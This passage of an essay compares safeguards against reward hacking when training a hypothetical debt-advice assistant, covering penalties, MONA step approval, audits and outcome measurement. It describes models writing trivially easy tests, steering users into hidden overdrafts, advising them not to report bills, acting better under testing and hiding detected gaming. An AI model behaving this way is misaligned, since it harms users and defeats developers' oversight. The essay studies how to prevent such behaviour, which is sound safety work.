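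Users may also have good reasons to keep a debt, such as finishing a training course. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) offers a possible second measure. It trains a coding assistant to increase what its user can do next, partly by helping them reach important decision points. The developer of a debt-advice assistant might ask users what they want at the start and check later whether they still have realistic choices. This is only an analogy, because writing code has little in common with choosing between rent and a loan repayment.

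### Weaker training

Economists recommend a weaker reward when an indicator is poorly aligned with its purpose. AI developers can do something similar by penalising a model for moving away from its original answers. If β is the strength of this penalty and a shortcut earns g more than honest advice, training that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of the shortcut by

e^(g / β)

With g = 1 and β = 0.2, the odds rise 148-fold. A shortcut that the original model used once in 1,000 answers would appear in about 13 per cent of them, but one it used once in 20 would appear in about 89 per cent. The penalty therefore protects better against bizarre advice than against ordinary advice that happens to score well, such as suggesting a loan from a relative. Wahi makes the general point that a small change in behaviour can be enough to exploit an error close to where the model started.

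The experimental evidence is mixed. Fu and colleagues found that a stronger penalty lowered the reward score and improved the answers. But Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that such penalties slow training and may not improve results. Their alternative steers training away from places where a small change makes a large difference to the reward, since the reward is often wrong there. It outperformed the usual penalty in their experiments, but they do not show that it helps when a reward is wrong across a wide range of cases. The missing family loan is probably that kind of error, because the reward is wrong for a loan of any size.

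### Approving steps instead of results

Human advisers could instead judge each piece of advice when the assistant gives it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained models this way, so that later results could not reinforce earlier steps. In one task, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which bad programs could pass. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

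For the debt assistant, MONA would help against plans that take several steps. The assistant might persuade a user to link only one of two bank accounts, then months later suggest an overdraft on the other. Under MONA, the first piece of advice would earn no reward from the hidden overdraft, and an adviser would probably not approve of leaving an account out. MONA does not help when a single reply can game the reward, as when the assistant tells a user not to report a bill.

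The approval must not depend on results either. Farquhar and colleagues also trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second model, which decided whether to lend. Neither model was supposed to use the applicant's nationality, but it began to affect decisions again when approval of the summary depended on how the second model's decision turned out. Farquhar and colleagues therefore object to ratings made in hindsight, the method Liang and colleagues recommend.

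The disagreement is partly about which failures matter most. Judging replies in hindsight exposes a single misleading reply that sounded good at the time. Requiring approval in advance removes the incentive for a long scheme that reviewers do not understand. But advisers cannot approve what they do not recognise as good, so the assistant would lose some of the benefit of learning from outcomes. A reasonable compromise would be to train on advisers' approval and keep the six-month debts as an audit test, though the assistant would then no longer be trained on outcomes.

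| Protection | Basis for the verdict | Likely value for the debt assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome data out of reach | Experiments with coding agents and simulated shoppers | Good against coached reports, little against unrecorded debts |
| Second outcome kept out of training | Experiments | Good at revealing gaming, but does not prevent it |
| Random deep reviews | Experiments with small models | Good if they are frequent and well aimed, but expensive |
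| Smooth rewards | Experiments on levelling off, analogy for fairness between users | Moderate, and better with a forecast for each user |
| Counting everyone who started | Analogy and theory | Probably good, if data on leavers are available |
| Paired measures | Experiments on harmful answers, analogy for users' lives | Uncertain |
| Weaker training | Mixed experiments | Weak against ordinary-looking advice |
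| Approval of steps | Experiments in three artificial tasks | Good against long schemes, at some cost in performance |

### What it takes to measure a user's outcome

People often seek help when their debts are at their worst, so their debts can fall without any advice. This also complicates all the protections that use debt figures. If users' debts fall by £300 and those of similar people on a waiting list fall by £250, the assistant has contributed only £50. Detecting a difference that small would again take about 25,000 people in each group. The comparison would also give only an average effect, so it could not show which conversations deserved a reward.

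*Tailored to you* (2026) recruited 992 people to seek advice from language models every day for five days, and compared two kinds of personalised model with an ordinary one. If debts varied as much as in the earlier example, a study that split the same number of people into three equal groups could reliably detect only differences of about £440 or more, and it would have to last six months.

A developer could estimate what would have happened without the assistant. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used past behaviour to predict how recommendations would change people's preferences. They suggested treating the changes that would have happened anyway as safe, but tested this only on simulated users.

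Delay is another problem, because a company that updates its assistant every few hours would receive six-month results for a version it had long since replaced. The data are also very private, and the people in the most trouble may be the least willing to share them.

### How a trained model differs from staff

A developer can put the same user's question to a model a thousand times, or repeat the training with a different reward. Li and colleagues examined models before training and correctly predicted, in 33 of 39 runs, whether an audit design would suppress cheating. Hospitals have no comparable way to try out a target, and Chicago could afford to retest only a few of its classrooms.

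Training shapes a model's dispositions as well as its incentives. A manager who games a target for a bonus may stop when the bonus ends, but a model can keep the habit after training. Telling the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable can limit the wider effect on its behavior, although telling employees the same thing would probably lead to more cheating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared this technique with penalties in coding tasks and in medical conversations that partly rewarded flattery. The best methods performed about as well as training without an opportunity to hack, with no significant increase in hacking.

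One model could repeat the same flaw to millions of users, whereas a human adviser who keeps suggesting family loans affects only their own clients. A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it than with real users. Penalising the gaming that developers detect may teach a model to hide it.

The strongest reason to distrust the analogy is that protections often work by changing what people expect. Gujarat's pollution auditors probably became more honest partly because they knew the rules had changed. A model in training learns from the scores it receives, so an audit changes its behaviour mainly when it catches something. Professional pride can also keep a doctor from gaming a badly designed target, but a developer cannot assume that a model has an equivalent. Protections are therefore more likely to carry over if they change what the reward measures than if they rely on fear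 of being caught.
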